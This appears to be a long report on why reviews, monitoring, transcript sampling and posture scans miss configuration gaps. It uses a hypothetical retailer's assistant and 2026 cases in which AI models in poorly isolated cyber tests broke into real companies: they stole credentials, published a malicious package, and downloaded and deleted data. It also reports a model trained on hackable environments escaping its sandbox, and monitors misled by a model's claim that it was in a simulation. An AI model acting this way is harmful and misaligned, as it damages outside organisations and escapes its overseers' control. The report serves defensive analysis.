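The retailer's reviewers could not have caught the gap in the upload route, because the route did not yet exist when they did their review. On launch day, the design document, the configuration file and the running gateway all matched, and the filter covered the only route there was. The reviewers would still have approved the system with a longer test or a better scanner.

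The reviewers could at most have made the gap less likely. A reviewer thinking about future routes might have asked for the gateway to filter every route by default, so that a developer would have to switch the filter off deliberately.

A separate review of the upload change would have had a real chance of catching the gap. The reviewer would have seen code that extracts text from files and a few lines that add a route. But the gap is a missing line, which is hard to spot in a list of changed lines, and the filter on the chat route might have reassured the reviewer. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri saw Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model make much the same mistake when it reviewed code. It would identify a security-relevant pattern, find a similar protection on a neighbouring function, and stop without checking whether that protection covered the code in question.

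### What human reviewers catch

Some of the best evidence on what reviewers miss comes from ordinary code review, in which colleagues read each change before it joins the main code. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's Chromebook operating system. They searched about 405,000 reviews from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They also traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty changes.

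| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |

Reviewers were good at finding defects they could see in a few lines of code, but bad at finding those that required running the code or understanding much more of the system. Access control defects are in the second group, because a reviewer can't tell whether a permission is right without knowing who will use it and what for. This is a problem for reviews of AI services, where many of the important settings are access rules.

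Paul and colleagues collected the defects that reviewers caught separately from those they missed, much as medical researchers might compare 500 patients with 400 healthy people. The proportion missed (374 of 890, or 42%) therefore depends on how the team searched for each group, and isn't the rate at which reviewers miss security defects. The perfect score for dangerous functions may also be partly an artefact, because if a reviewer overlooks one, whoever discovers the problem later may well classify it as the memory error it caused.

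The study also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a defect if the change touched many directories, and more likely to if it was a bug fix or the review took longer. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews were less likely to catch defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or had less time for each review, or that finding security defects takes a skill that general reviewing doesn't teach.

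Older research on configuration shows why a brief test before launch can miss a bad setting. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied latent errors, which are wrong settings that cause no trouble until the software first uses them. The study covered six widely used server programs and focused on reliability settings, such as those that control backups or switching to a spare machine. Each program left between 4.7% and 38.6% of these settings unchecked at startup. In one case, a setting in the web proxy Squid pointed to a program that didn't exist. Squid needed that program only to rotate its logs, so it ran normally for days before it hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours.

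Most of these errors caused outages rather than security gaps, but a security setting, such as an unused permission to issue refunds, can be latent in the same way. Obvious errors such as typos also got through, and Xu and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which such errors made up 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents.

Developers often added checks for bad settings to their software only after something broke. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) reports that 50 of 67 changes to the code that checks settings came after users had reported failures or other problems. Simple mistakes were also common in the scripts that set up servers. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) counts 46,600 suspicious patterns in 50,323 scripts, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. An automated tool counted these patterns,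 so some may be harmless.

### AI reviewers and AI-written configuration

AI tools now do some of this reviewing, but early versions did it poorly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview of Copilot's review feature on deliberately vulnerable programs in early 2025. The preview made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. It also skipped many configuration files as unsupported, including the one that lists an Android app's permissions. Copilot's chat feature could find vulnerabilities in that Android file, so the underlying model was probably not the obstacle.

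The Airbnb study tested more capable models, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on flaws that the company had already confirmed and fixed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave each model 40 changes that had introduced a flaw, without telling it that there were flaws to find. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Sonnet 32% and Opus 18%. The models did better when searching a whole repository that contained a known flaw, finding 37% to 71% of the flaws over 49 cases. The samples are small and come from one company, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the rates are probably out of date.

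How the models failed may matter more for configuration. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus gave its verdict without opening any other file. Most of these changes were small, such as a one-line parameter edit, a new feature flag or a change to a configuration file. The instructions probably encouraged this, since the models were supposed to report only problems the change had introduced and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. Companies have good reason to give such instructions, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that flags too much. But a change to a single setting can look trivial and still open a system to strangers. The study is probably weak evidence of how often AI reviewers catch configuration gaps in general, because it left out flaws fixed outside the application code.

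AI also writes some of the configuration that reviewers have to check. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had AI models write infrastructure templates for 100 tasks, then ran three scanners on them and on 634 templates written by people. Among templates of similar size, the AI-written ones had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner findings per resource, depending on the model. About half the prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open port, but with those prompts excluded, every model still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. The human rate may be somewhat low because those templates came from public collections, which are probably tidier than what engineers write in a hurry. The difference was largest for templates with a single resource, which a busy reviewer is also most likely to approve without checking closely.

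Scanners apply different checks, and a failed check isn't always a security gap. In the Terraform study by Vargas and colleagues, the best model was a version of Claude Opus. When the prompt listed the specific security checks to satisfy, 124 of its 134 templates passed the scanner Trivy, but only 31 passed another scanner, Checkov. The two most common Checkov findings were that a storage bucket had no event notifications and that it had no copy in another region, neither of which would let a stranger in. Listing the checks made a large difference, since only 4 of the model's templates passed Trivy when the prompt gave no security guidance. Fine-tuning may also help AI reviewers. *GenSIaC* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for the task recognise weaknesses in infrastructure code much better than the same models without that training.

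### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Even a well-designed review can fail if there is too much to review, as Anthropic found in spring 2026. The company trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in an automated environment that scores the results. If a flaw in an environment lets a model score well by cheating, training can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic vets each environment before using it, much as a company reviews a product before launch, although an environment is not a public service.

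The vetting had grown from a handful of automated classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. By spring, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A human had to rule on each flagged environment, and staff could no longer keep up with filtering or fixing the flawed ones. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company works hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

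In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers overhauled the software so that environments and their scoring had to follow an agreed specification, while each environment's owners tested and fixed it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process entirely. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each fixed environment had to pass certification again before Anthropic used it in another training run.

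Over 10% is a large share for environments already in production. But Anthropic has not published how many environments it has, or how many of the flagged ones were misconfigured rather than broken in some other way, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often vetting misses a configuration gap.

Some flawed environments stayed in training even though the automated monitors had flagged them, because human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. Others went undetected. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also wants to make the monitors more precise, which suggests that a fair number of their flags were wrong. Reviewers who see many false alarms can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags, including correct ones.

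### The case for review

Studies of missed defects make review look worse than it is, because outsiders rarely see the defects it catches. Reviewers caught the 516 defects in the Chromium OS study before the changes were merged into the main code, so no outside scan could have counted them. If a reviewer gets a login added to a model server before launch, scans never list that server as open. Nobody knows how many gaps reviewers prevent. Reviewers can also read settings that outsiders can't see, such as the permissions of the assistant's database account.

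Anthropic suspects that its vetting prevented incidents more severe than the ones it had. To see what flawed training environments can do, it trained a model on 80 that monitoring or review had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off space meant to contain it, and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that keeping such environments out of training is worth a good deal of effort, but it doesn't measure how much harm the vetting prevented, because 80 flawed environments are far more than the few that vetting might miss.

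A gap is also easiest to repair during review. Xu and colleagues point out that before a setting goes live, an administrator can correct it without involving the developers, and the mistake has not yet spread to thousands of machines. In one large storage company's records, latent errors accounted for 48% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones, and took about 30% longer to diagnose on average. Fixing a security gap may take only a one-line edit at any stage, but after launch the owner may also have to replace keys that strangers could have copied, work out what those strangers read, and tell customers about it.

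## How monitoring of the live system misses a gap

The retailer's security team watches the live assistant day and night, so it can notice problems that arose after the reviewers approved the system. But runtime monitoring relies on events, and an event has to get through several steps before anyone acts on it. Many events don't get through all of them, and some configuration gaps never produce an event.

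### From event to decision

Suppose a stranger logs in to the retailer's gateway as an administrator at 3 a.m. For monitoring to catch this, the gateway first has to record the login in a log. A forwarding program then has to copy the entry to a central store, where a rule or an anomaly model has to flag it and raise an alert. Finally, an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles alerts, has to read the alert and decide that it matters.

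Monitoring misses the login at the first step if the gateway records only failed logins, or if nobody turned on its logging. Some equipment can't run standard monitoring software at all. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned security firm's investigations in 2025, gives network edge devices and hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) as examples. Attackers target these systems because they can work there without setting off alerts.

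Log entries can also go missing during collection, or expire before anyone needs them. Many companies keep logs for 90 days. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, Mandiant found that the intruders had stayed for 393 days on average. A company with 90 days of logs that discovered such an intruder could no longer see how they had got in.

Many recorded events fail to raise an alert. The security firm Picus runs simulated attacks to test organisations' defences. According to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, the organisations logged 58% of these attacks on average, but only 14% produced a meaningful alert. Of the failures in detection rules, 49% were due to performance problems and 41% to problems with log collection. Picus sells this kind of test, and simulated attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real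 ones, but the drop from 58% to 14% is too large for these factors alone to explain.

Security teams also weaken their own rules, usually for good reasons. If every upgrade of an antivirus program sets off a rule, an analyst adds an exclusion so the rule ignores them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exclusions through nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Many of the old ones may still be justified, but although an analyst dealing with a noisy rule has a reason to add an exclusion, nobody has the job of checking later whether it is still needed.

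### Too many alerts

An analyst would then have to pick out the alert about the 3 a.m. login from many others. Most alerts are false or unimportant, which is hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million events belong to attacks, and that a very good detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts will be correct. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this base-rate problem, which the researcher Axelsson set out two decades earlier, as a main cause of alert fatigue.

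In a real system, successful attacks can account for very few of the alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The alerts averaged about 134,000 a day from 2018 to 2020, and about 25,000 a day from late 2020 to 2022, after the centre had begun to block some attackers automatically. Of these later alerts, 27% came from failed attacks and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly match a rule but have an acceptable explanation, such as a weak encryption key on a server that the centre is about to retire. Only 1,114 of the later alerts, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and a single break-in seems to account for 1,101 of those.

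Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts. That still left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each. The centre's monitoring tool also merged related alerts to reduce the load, but this removed useful detail, so if an attacker scanned 200 machines, the tool recorded one alert without listing the machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts until they went back to the much larger connection logs, which the centre keeps for two years.

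Estimates of how many alerts go uninvestigated vary. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 28% from a survey of 250 professionals by the vendor Prophet Security. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the share at nearly half in many organisations. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an even higher share, from a study commissioned by Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. Respondents are probably estimating, and may disagree on what counts as investigating an alert. In the Prophet survey, 60% said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a material incident. This doesn't mean that 60% of ignored alerts become incidents, because each respondent needed to remember only one such case.

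Better ranking of alerts can help a great deal. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts on five features, including their severity and how many different rules had fired on the same machine at about the same time. They measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Ranking by severity alone gave 72% on average over eight datasets, and the best combinations of features gave 92%. Most of the data came from test networks, but the method needs no training and a SOC can try it at little cost.

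However, two of the five features might lower the ranking of alerts about configuration gaps. The method scores an alert as riskier if its type is rare and if it occurs at irregular times, because harmless automated tasks tend to set off the same alert repeatedly. A warning that fires every night because a server accepts connections without a password would score low on both features. It might still rank near the top because of its severity, depending on how the SOC weights the features.

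AI can read alerts much faster than people. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, a survey of 444 SOC staff and managers, Crowley (2026) found that 79% were using AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The backlog may therefore shrink considerably over the next few years. But reading alerts faster or ranking them better won't help with a gap that raises no alert.

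### Why a standing gap can be silent

Monitoring collects events, so it can miss a wrong setting that stays in place without causing any. When an engineer opens a server to the internet, the cloud provider may record the change, which gives the security team a chance to notice it that day among thousands of others. After that, the server stays open and there is nothing new to record until somebody connects. A setting that was wrong from the start may not produce even the first record. For example, the assistant has never used its permission to issue refunds, so the permission has left no trace in its logs.

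Crowley asked what prompts SOC teams to respond. The most common answers were alerts from security software on individual machines (86%), automated alerts from the central log system (78%) and reports from users (77%). Only 63% mentioned proactive hunting, in which analysts search for signs of an intruder without waiting for an alert. Hunters also look mostly for traces of activity, so they could easily miss a misconfiguration that nobody has exploited.

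When a stranger uses the gap, the access can look legitimate. The attack that set off most of the supercomputing centre's 1,114 alerts came in November 2021, through a database in which one username had no password. The attacker found the database at 3:42 a.m., logged in with that username, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the server. No alert fired before or during the break-in, presumably because the database's settings allowed the login. The first alert came at 3:44, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. Over a thousand more followed, and at 7:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off.

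The monitoring detected the attacker's scans almost at once, and the SOC stopped them the same morning. But it detected what the attacker did with the server, not the missing password. Yang and colleagues point out that the attack would have been hard to detect if the attacker had stayed quiet after getting in. The same attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. Each scan raised an alert, but scans are so common there that none stood out.

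The centre investigated 11 successful attacks in the period covered by the alerts, and network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Software on individual machines might have caught some of the four, but Yang and colleagues did not have access to its alerts. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, which makes strangers harder to pick out than at most companies.

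Anomaly detection doesn't need a rule for each kind of attack, because it learns a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. But if the gap already exists during the learning period, the baseline includes the activity that the gap allows. Suppose a company launches a model server that is open to the internet by mistake, and strangers from thirty countries use it every day. An anomaly detector trained on the first month of traffic will treat those visitors as normal, and may not raise an alert until someone closes the server and traffic suddenly drops.

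Soldjalali suggests testing the monitoring after fixing a wrong setting: the team deliberately restores the wrong setting and checks that its tools flag the change. This is a good test of whether monitoring can detect a gap that returns. It works because the repair has given the team a correct state to compare with, so it can't find a gap that has always been part of the baseline.

Monitoring also depends on a list of machines. A server sends its logs to the central store only if someone has set it up to do so, and the sales team's trade-fair chatbot probably hasn't been set up that way. If a company lists 200 machines and all 200 send logs, its dashboard will show 100% coverage, even if employees are running 12 unlisted machines and the true figure is 94%.

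Security leaders know about this problem in general terms. When Crowley asked them for the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully, the most common answer, from 24%, was a lack of visibility across the whole organisation. A SOC can also lose track of its own equipment. When Yang and colleagues ranked the attackers that the supercomputing centre had blocked, the most persistent, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

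Mandiant recommends regularly testing whether critical systems produce the logs that the security team expects. This would reveal a listed server that has stopped sending logs, but finding unlisted servers requires searching the network or the internet.

### The support assistant's healthy upload route

The retailer's upload route is on the list and sends its logs as it should. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 requests a day, 9,700 through the chat window and 300 as uploads. The dashboard shows each route's traffic, errors, response time and number of blocked messages. The filter blocks about 40 messages a day on the chat route but none on the upload route, because nobody attached it there.

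One alert fires if blocked messages rise sharply, which could mean that someone is attacking the assistant. Another fires if the filter stops responding. Neither can fire for the upload route, because it has no filter. When a customer uploads a PDF containing a request that the chat window would have blocked, the service logs a successful upload and a normal reply. The dashboard therefore shows no blocked uploads, and anyone comparing the two routes may well wrongly conclude that customers make fewer prohibited requests when they upload files.

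The dashboard shows zero blocked messages both when the filter finds nothing wrong and when it examines nothing. The retailer could tell these cases apart by also counting the messages that the filter examines. The dashboard would then show that the filter examined all 9,700 messages on the chat route and none of the 300 on the upload route. A synthetic check would also reveal this gap.

### Reading a sample of conversations

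Companies can also have people or AI models read some of a service's conversations, including ones that raised no alert. This could catch the upload gap, because a reader might notice the assistant answering something it should have refused. The chance of catching it depends on how many conversations the gap has affected and what share of conversations the company reviews.

Let s be the share of sessions that the retailer reviews, chosen at random, and k the number of affected sessions. Each affected session has a chance of 1 − s of escaping review. If the choices are independent, the chance that all k escape is (1 − s)^k, so the chance of reviewing at least one is

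1 − (1 − s)^k

If the retailer reviews 5% of sessions and six customers have each used a PDF to get a forbidden request through, the chance of reviewing at least one of those six sessions is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so the retailer will probably miss them all. The table shows how this chance changes with the share of sessions reviewed and the number affected.

| Share of sessions reviewed | 1 affected session | 6 affected sessions | 60 affected sessions |
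|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Random review is therefore fairly good at finding a gap that people use often, but poor at finding one that only a few people use. The chance of finding a gap grows over time. If six sessions a week are affected, a 5% review has a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them within ten weeks. The gap stays open until then, and if it leaks customers' addresses, even one affected session may be unacceptable.

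The formula holds only if the sample is random, and often it isn't. A company short of reviewers has good reason to have them read conversations that a filter has flagged. At the retailer, this would reduce the chance of reviewing an affected upload from 26% to zero, because no filter examines uploads. Sampling by customer instead of by session can also change the chance. If one customer made all six uploads and the retailer reviews every session of a random 5% of customers, the chance is only 5%.

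The formula also holds only if a reviewer who opens an affected session recognises the problem. If reviewers recognise it only half the time, s becomes s/2 and the 26% falls to about 14%. They may do worse if the review screen shows the chat but not the text of the uploaded file, since the assistant's reply could look harmless without the request.

People also tend to miss things they rarely see. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a study in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the share of malicious ones fell. In another study it cites, two groups practised on simulated alarms, of which 52% were real for one group and 12% for the other. Both then judged a new set in which 32% were real, and the group that had seen more real alarms in practice caught more of the real ones. A reviewer at the retailer might read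 thousands of ordinary conversations about late parcels before reaching an affected one. An AI reviewer wouldn't get bored, but it would still need a way to tell that the assistant should have refused the request.

### What posture scanning adds

Much of this would matter less if the retailer also ran posture scans. A scanner reads settings directly, so it can find an open server that nobody has visited or a refund permission that nobody has used. A scan could also have found the supercomputing centre's passwordless database account before the attacker did. Yang and colleagues list insufficient internal scanning among the causes of that break-in. For common mistakes on known systems, posture scanning is probably the best single way to find standing gaps that monitoring misses because nobody has used them.

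But a scanner needs an inventory, too. It usually gets one from the cloud accounts connected to it, which is more reliable than a list kept by hand because the scanner will find a new server in those accounts even if nobody reported it. It won't find a server in an account that an employee opened with a personal credit card, or a model running on a computer under someone's desk.

Monitoring also checks only what its rules cover, and a standard set is unlikely to include the retailer's requirement for a filter on every route. Comparing the gateway with its configuration file wouldn't help either, because the two match. The retailer could write its own rule, which would catch the gap on the next scan, but someone would first have to realize that a route might lack the filter.

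Finally, a scanner can check only the settings it has permission to read. With access to the retailer's cloud account, it could see which machines accept traffic from the internet, but it might need a separate login to see which filters the gateway attaches to which routes. Companies are reluctant to give one program access to everything, since anyone who stole its credentials could use them to find every weakness. When a scanner can't read a setting, it should report the result as "unknown", but if the summary page counts only failed checks, an unknown looks the same as a pass.

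Finding a wrong setting doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it soon. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined security problems in the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies. It took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and wrong permissions to be resolved, while half of the problems with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were resolved within a month. The difference may arise because narrowing a permission can break something that depends on it, so the owner first has to find out who uses it. An alert that has been on the dashboard for months is easy to ignore.

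### Who discovers the problem first

Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else, which suggests that their monitoring missed it. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%, often with a ransom demand. Detection may be improving, since victims discovered only 43% of intrusions themselves in 2024. But the median time that intruders went undetected also rose, from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers, and the median for each of these was 122 days.

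These figures come from organisations whose intrusions were serious enough for Mandiant to investigate. A company that catches an intruder within minutes may not need outside help, so the 52% could understate how well monitoring works. It could also overstate it, because intrusions that no one has noticed can't be counted. The figures cover intrusions of every kind, and they measure time from when the attacker gets in. If the attacker used a configuration gap, that gap may already have been open for months.

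Verizon's evidence is more relevant because it separates out breaches that began with an employee's mistake. Verizon uses the term misconfiguration for cases where someone puts a data store on the internet without proper access controls. In its latest data, which runs from November 2024 to October 2025, security researchers discovered these cases more often than anyone else did. When someone makes the related mistake of putting private data on a public server, customers typically discover it by searching for their own names and finding their records. Outsiders can also report gaps before any breach, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested OpenAI's products.

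This doesn't show that owners miss most of their misconfigured data stores, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised is confirmed to have seen the data. A store that its owner found and closed in time wouldn't be counted. But when a researcher finds an exposed store, the owner has to work out who else may have read it first. Verizon notes that nobody knows how often less scrupulous visitors have quietly copied the same data. The owner's logs might show whether this happened if they record who read the store and go back far enough. Mandiant warns that without such logs, the owner may have to assume that all of its customers' data was stolen and tell them so.

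## The AI security tests of 2026 that were left connected to the internet

The company Irregular builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got onto the public internet from such tests and entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest known case is from January, and nobody seems to have noticed the open connection until late July.

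These were test environments, not public services, and scanning their incoming routes from outside would probably have missed the open connection. But the companies have published a lot about their controls, which owners of exposed model servers almost never do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded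 that the target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks later, reports that Opus 4.7 also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the first account left out.

### What each side believed about isolation

Every prompt in these incidents told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic writes that neither company knew the connection was open, and blames it on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage and a "misconfiguration" in another. A misconfiguration suggests that both companies wanted the tests isolated and somebody set them up wrongly, but with a misunderstanding, each company may have set up its part exactly as it thought they had agreed.

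There is some evidence for two explanations of why the tests were left connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations were typically connected to the internet. If so, an engineer at Irregular might have seen an open connection and considered it normal. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation in November. According to *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), he told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that Irregular fixed this the same day, and that there had been time pressure.

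According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, with settings that vary between experiments. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, so the correct internet setting depends on the test. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the old process could leave the setup unclear.

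Whichever explanation is right, this was a configuration gap, since the labs expected isolation and the running settings did not provide it.

### What nobody verified before the runs

Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem. This would have been easy in the Opus 4.7 case because the model's machine had direct internet access, and a tester could have tried to open any public website from it. The Mythos 5 case was harder because that model got online with credentials it found during the exercise. A tester who checked only the starting machine might have concluded that the environment was sealed.

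Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website. It checked the fictional company's name this time too, but missed a little-known domain. Irregular calls this human oversight, and also points out that somebody can register a matching domain after a test has been written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular doesn't make clear which of these happened. Irregular proposes rechecking names before each run, among other remedies, but he argues that this directly addresses only domains that appear later. Rechecking could also catch a domain that the first check missed, but probably only if it is more thorough.

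The exercises themselves also had a problem. Both Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets and then looked for others online. If the intended targets had been easy to reach, the models might never have used the open connection. The gap was therefore much like the latent errors that Xu and colleagues studied.

A trial run would probably have looked normal because the incidents were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic first counted six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, though it isn't clear how many of those runs came from Irregular.

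### What monitoring existed

Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It later wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has not published the sample size, but a small random sample could easily have missed all six runs, just as it could miss the retailer's six uploads.

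Reviewing transcripts afterwards also can't stop an intrusion. According to Anthropic, the runs behind the incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its first malicious package at around its 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an email address and a phone number to register an account. Someone watching the run's network connections would have had hours to end it.

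The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products. This was deliberate, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do, but it made isolation more important.

Irregular had logs too, but says they were hard to monitor for several reasons. The volume of traffic was enormous, and the incidents usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns. The models were also supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security tools flagged much of their legitimate work. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling such tests.

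Irregular's argument is strongest for tests that are meant to have internet access, where the monitor has to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones. In a sealed test, any connection to a public address is wrong, even if it doesn't look like an attack. An alert for such connections would have been simple, but someone would first have had to record that the test was supposed to be sealed.

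Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on a public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents found first. However, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's statement that its environment was simulated. People had made a similar mistake when they relied on the prompt's statement that there was no internet access.

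### How Anthropic found the gap

A different incident led to the discovery. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those models had to break out, whereas Irregular's tests were already connected to the internet. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for signs that Claude had got online during tests.

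| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems during a test |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic finds first |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
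| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the results of a much larger search |

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs attacked the same company. Anthropic needed about a day to find them once it looked, although the oldest dated from April.

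Despite its size, the review was incomplete. Anthropic says it had AI agents do the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, and that the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missed transcripts included the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Like a posture scan with an incomplete inventory, the first search could not detect problems in the records it left out.

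Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of a search this large. The result also doesn't rule out less serious cases. Since one of Anthropic's monitors had believed a model's claim that it was in a simulation, the Claude reviewing the transcripts could conceivably have made the same mistake.

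Anthropic, like Irregular, had faulty settings. Its review of recent tests run on its own systems found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### What the affected organisations and other labs noticed

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package within about an hour, but nobody seems to have traced it back to a test. Irregular said the company whose name it had accidentally used lacked several common security measures, so it is not very surprising that the company also failed to notice an intruder.

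The other labs disclosed their incidents over the next several weeks. OpenAI (2026) learned from Irregular on July 29 that one of its models had exploited a real website in the same kind of name mix-up. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the Shepparton News reports. According to EconoTimes, Meta's model had changed a website's database in early July, and the company's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked Meta to describe the misconfiguration and explain when and how it had first detected the activity.

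Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July, so Google had probably known for about seven weeks.

None of these accounts describes a lab noticing an intrusion while the test was still running. All four labs used the same supplier, so their cases are not independent failures, and we can't use them to estimate how often AI tests in general are left connected to the internet.

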